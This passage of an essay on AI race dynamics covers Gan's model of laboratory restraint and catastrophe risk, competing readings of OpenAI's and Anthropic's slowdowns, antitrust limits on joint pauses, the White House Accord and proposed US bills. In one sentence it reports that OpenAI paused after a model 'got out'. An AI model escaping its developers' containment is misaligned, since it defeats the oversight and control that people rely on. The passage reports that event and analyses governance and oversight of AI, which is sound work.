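Gan's model gives an idea of how much a single firm could achieve by holding back much further. At the start, three laboratories are racing, each uses half its computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens if one laboratory cuts its research share and its rivals respond as they like, and what happens if a common rule makes all three cut by the same amount.

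| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if one laboratory cuts alone | Chance of catastrophe, one laboratory cuts | Chance of catastrophe, all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A laboratory acting alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction that a common rule would. One laboratory out of three could hardly be expected to achieve much more than a third, though Gan stresses how small this share is. Restraint by one firm is useful in this model, but it leaves most of the danger in place, and the firm that holds back gives up much of its chance at the prize.

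The result also depends on every laboratory adding separately to the risk. If only the most advanced AI is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a rival may overtake a leader that holds back, and the leader's restraint would then reduce the risk by less.

Anthropic's delay is far smaller than any of these cuts. By Gan's formulas, a laboratory would have to lower its research share from 50% to about 38% to finish the whole transition six weeks later. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%, or to about 72% if all three laboratories did the same. Rivals would barely react, because Gan's baseline happens to be the point where a small slowdown by one laboratory makes the others neither speed up nor slow down. If Anthropic's delay moves the finish by only two or three days, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

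By the same formulas, finishing six weeks late lowers a laboratory's expected value by about 4%, mostly because it becomes less likely to win the prize. But the delay also raises its chance of surviving to collect anything by about 4%, so the two effects nearly cancel. They cancel because a racing laboratory has already chosen the pace at which going slightly faster or slower makes no difference to its expected profit. A small delay is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is sacrificing its own interests.

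It could still be evidence of what the firm believes. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would see no gain in return for losing the 4%, so rivals could infer from a real six-week setback that the firm's leaders are worried. But such a company would lose only about 0.2% from a setback of two or three days, and it might accept that loss for a reputation for taking the danger seriously.

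Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold. At the pace set by the rule, one more month of delay reduces the danger by far less than a self-interested laboratory would want in return for waiting, so each would speed up again. But in Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one pace for the whole transition and can't change it after seeing a rival speed up. The model therefore leaves out the retaliation that tacit coordination depends on, and its result applies only to pledges that aren't defended in this way.

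### Four readings of the same record

The firms' conduct might be early tacit coordination, talk that commits them to nothing, caution that each firm chose independently, or an effort to influence regulators and investors. These explanations can overlap, since a company may do something prudent and time the announcement to help its lobbying.

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, without implying that the speaker is lying. The endorsements of 12 September fit that description, but OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's staff transfers do not. Cheap talk can still be useful in a stag hunt, but so far the firms' cheap talk hasn't included details that a rival could match.

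The positioning explanation has more support. Amodei published his first essay 52 days before the midterm elections, in a week when an Anthropic researcher's resignation had alarmed the public and Congress. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in Berkowitz's report of the same day, accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The November announcement, which came with proposals for legislation, was made about a month before a new Congress and less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

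However, positioning explains the timing of the announcements better than it explains the acts themselves. A company that wanted only to influence legislation could have published the same essay without moving 100 people away from revenue-earning work. OpenAI's August pause came before most of the political pressure. By Sacks's test, a firm that slows down before any law requires it has partly answered the charge of regulatory capture.

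Each firm's independent caution explains most of the sacrifices it made. OpenAI stopped when a model got out and started again after improving its security. It also held back a model that failed its tests and released a later one. Anthropic says it delayed to meet a higher standard of its own. A careful firm with no rivals might have done all of this, although it would presumably have waited longer.

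Tacit coordination has the least evidence behind it so far. Executives have said they want mutual restraint, and the two leading firms have each slowed down for a few weeks. But neither has visibly changed its pace in response to the other, and no firm has said how it would respond if a rival abandoned restraint.

The readings make different predictions about what a firm that has slowed down will do next.

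| Reading | A rival speeds up | A rival matches the delay | The safety work is finished | Politicians and investors lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | Ends the delay early | Continues or repeats it | Holds back as long as rivals do | No change |
| Independent prudence | No change | No change | Resumes | No change |
| Positioning | Depends on how it would look | Looks for a new way to stand out | Resumes when convenient | Stops delaying |

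If the restraint was only talk, the firm's use of computing power never changed in the first place, which an embedded evaluator could check.

January will be an early test of why Anthropic is waiting. If its security and alignment work is unfinished and it waits longer while OpenAI trains at full speed, that would be evidence of prudence. If it starts training as soon as a rival announces a large run, with the work still unfinished, its restraint was conditional on its rivals' restraint. That alone wouldn't prove tacit coordination, because firms that are racing without coordinating also speed up when a close rival does.

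Better evidence of tacit coordination would come if Anthropic and OpenAI both stayed well below full speed for several months, with no accident, law or chip shortage to explain it, and one then sped up soon after the other did. Racing alone would not predict the slowdown, because models of patent races predict the most effort when firms are level, as these two nearly are. Prudence alone would not predict that one firm would speed up soon after the other.

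Even a good record in 2026 would leave some doubt about later years. A third reader of StanislavKrym's post doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, since Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Similarly, in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, an uncommitted player imitates a committed one for most of the game and stops near the end. A firm that plans to race at the end can therefore behave until then just like one that never will.

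## Competition law and binding common rules

In the pricing experiments, messages worked best when sellers said exactly what each of them would do. Competition law is strictest about that kind of message. Four AI companies that slow down because each is watching the others are probably acting legally, but they risk triple damages if they write the same slowdown into a contract.

### Parallel conduct and agreement

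In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so whoever sues has to prove an agreement. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) involved something close to a tacit truce. Customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding, and parallel conduct alone doesn't show a conspiracy. A firm can also legally predict how its rivals will react and act on that prediction, which is all a trigger strategy requires.

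Plaintiffs therefore look for additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. One is conduct that would make no business sense for a firm acting alone. This is awkward for a firm that wants rivals to believe in its restraint, since a sacrifice large enough to convince them might also convince a jury that they had a secret deal. (The firm could answer that avoiding a disaster is in its own interest.)

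Once there is an agreement, US courts usually weigh its benefits against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. A safety defense could fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public.

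Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others building similar models pause too. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal pact is the most likely to hold because it includes commitments, verification and penalties, but it also carries the most legal risk because these are evidence of an agreement.

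Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it names limits on technical development as an example. It also bans "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel pricing proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. But in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that a single meeting between rivals can be enough to establish one. Firms that hold back without communicating therefore face about the same legal risk in Europe as in the United States, but talking privately with rivals may be riskier in Europe.

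Both systems restrict some exchanges of information. Rivals can usually compare safety-testing methods, but regulators treat sharing future plans, such as when the next training runs will start, much more seriously. Passing the plans through an intermediary doesn't remove the legal risk. An evaluator that works with several companies, as METR does, would face less risk publishing a statement about a company's pace than giving it privately to rivals.

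### Inviting rivals in public

Under the Sherman Act, an invitation to collude that nobody accepts isn't an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still treat it as an unfair method of competition, as it did with Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. On an earnings call in 2004, the company's chief executive said that Valassis would stop undercutting its rival to win customers, but would return to the price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. This was, in effect, a trigger strategy. Valassis settled in 2006 by promising not to make such invitations again, and paid no fine.

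The European Commission had similar concerns about container shipping companies that announced planned price rises on their websites. Fourteen of them agreed in 2016 to change how they announced increases, and the case also ended without a fine.

Anthropic has come fairly close to this wording. Felstead quotes an essay by Anthropic's research institute saying the company expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Valassis set a similar condition. But Anthropic was contributing to a public policy debate, and it gave no date or length for a pause. Those omissions make the statement legally safer but less useful to a rival that wants to match it.

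Subscribers have already sued over the September endorsements. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four customers filed a proposed class action on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They argue that the chief executives publicly agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

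The plaintiffs will have to show that the endorsements amounted to an agreement, which looks difficult because the endorsements committed the companies to so little. Even so, the case shows that vague public support for a slowdown can expose a company to legal fees and uncertainty.

### When carmakers slowed technology together

Competition authorities have dealt with firms that colluded over the pace of technology. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced air pollution.

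The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share their pollution-control patents without royalties, which they presented as cooperation in the public interest. According to the government, they also agreed to install new devices only on a common date and not to compete for publicity. In 1964 they told California that exhaust controls would have to wait until the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from outside suppliers. That approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers met the earlier date.

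Local officials helped expose the arrangement. Los Angeles County had pressed the companies about smog for years, and its air pollution chief publicly accused them of holding back. A federal grand jury investigated before the Justice Department brought its civil suit. The carmakers settled through a consent decree in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The decree banned further collusion and required them to license the shared patents free of charge to anyone who asked.

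Because the carmakers shared the patents, none of them could gain much by inventing a better device first. In Gan's model, complete publication of AI research slows laboratories for the same reason, though in the carmakers' case the public wanted faster development.

The European case concerned BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche. From 2009 to 2014 they met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that this assured each company that the others wouldn't compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

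Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission, which carried out inspections in 2017 and, in July 2021, fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the others. A secret pact to slow AI would have the same weakness, since each member could gain by being the first to report it.

The Commission reduced the fines partly because this was its first decision against a cartel that restricted only technical development. It also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardizing the AdBlue filler neck and jointly developing dosing software. AI companies could read this as support for common safety tests, but not for agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

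In both cases the collusion left the public breathing dirtier air. An AI slowdown is supposed to benefit the public, but a good purpose doesn't prevent an investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government planned to require. It closed the case in early 2020 without taking action.

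### An exemption, or only guidance

Amodei's September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Officials were mostly hostile. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Senator Josh Hawley said he would never agree to an exemption. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

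Not every official has ruled out cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in this year's defense bill. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would exempt the sharing of threat information, which is far narrower than letting companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

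Guidance has more support among lawyers than a formal exemption. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They were still working on them in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an AI slowdown for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt answers from the agencies about specific plans. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

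In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge qualifying research ventures and standards work by the rule of reason. But guidance from federal agencies only describes how those agencies intend to enforce the law, and it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

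EU law gives companies little more certainty. Article 101 permits some agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but since 2004 companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, though the Commission can give informal guidance. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised to bring the laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026).

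### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Ferguson complained that the companies want barriers that would protect them from new competitors. a16z, the venture capital firm co-founded by Ben Horowitz, had raised a related concern in April. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), the firm asks for legal protection that depends partly on the partners' market power and the industry's concentration. By that standard, the largest AI developers would be among the least likely to qualify. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), though they too propose a way to structure safety talks.

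Oligopoly theory partly supports this objection. If the leading companies slow down together, they can spend less on computing power and earn money from each model for longer. Gan's common rule sets the pace that maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, as a cartel would, and ignores customers' losses. It reduces the danger only because a disaster would also destroy the laboratories' profits. Gan therefore doesn't claim that the model proves an exemption would be harmless.

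Whether a joint slowdown is good for the public depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a year's delay costs people $200 billion in benefits from better AI, and a disaster would cost $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it doesn't lower the chance at all, the companies have done what the carmakers did. Cory Doctorow's 2023 essay *The Real AI Fight* dismisses the idea that language models might become dangerous superintelligences. Anyone who agrees with him should oppose even a well-designed joint slowdown.

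Even people who believe in the danger have reason to want outside checks, because the companies hold most of the evidence about whether a delay is making AI safer. A slowdown that regulators and independent evaluators can inspect is easier to defend than one the companies run themselves.

The details of a common rule also determine who benefits from it. Expensive tests that apply to every developer burden small companies most. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier helps followers catch up by holding the leaders back. If the limit also slowed the followers, it would preserve the leaders' positions, and the competition objection to common rules is strongest in that case.

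### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of protection: it will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

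The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish their audits, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Days after the signing, ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quoted Lina Khan calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had since agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

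Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by being first. Audits could make laboratories put more effort into safety, but in Gan's model the laboratories respond by going faster. When systems are safer, a delay reduces the danger by less, so laboratories have less reason to wait.

| Policy in Gan's model | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
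|---|---|---|
| Racing, no new policy | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Common speed rule, delay of at most 12 months | 8% | 47% |
| Common speed rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

By Gan's formulas, the fivefold increase in safety spending in the third row would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 46% if the laboratories kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 54%. A common rule that delayed the end of the transition by a year would lower the chance of catastrophe more than the extra spending does.

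In Gan's model, laboratories can't respond to each other during the race. Firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and there faster safety progress makes pacing easier instead. Audits could also help firms watch each other if the audits covered pace and the auditors published the results. The accord as written requires neither, so Gan's criticism is strongest against it.

The accord also raises an antitrust question, because the companies promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that lawyers at Crowell & Moring have warned that such meetings may cause concern.

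### Laws that would limit speed or block models

A law could require the restraint that companies can't safely promise each other. Felstead points out that obeying a legal mandate isn't a conspiracy. American companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the *Noerr* case in 1961, even when its purpose is to hurt competitors. Unlike tacit coordination, a law would bind a company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger.

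In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for risks in four areas, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that was too dangerous. His November essay went further. According to Mowshowitz, its five principles for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly leave states free to set stricter rules.

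Anthropic's lobbying was less ambitious. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they would affect the race.

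| Proposal | Main provision | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Indirect, through the threat of a block |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Delays releases, but not necessarily internal research |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Direct |

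If a government can block the release of models that fail its evaluations, rushing becomes less profitable because a company can't sell a model that fails. But if the power covers only releases, the company can still use the model to build the next one. Rivals will know this, so each company would still have reason to race in private. A limit on the growth of capabilities addresses this problem directly, and government evaluators could detect a breach long before a rival would.

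The SAFE AI Act is therefore the closest of the three to Gan's common rule, although it would not bind Chinese developers. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the entire transition takes in Gan's scenario if the laboratories race.
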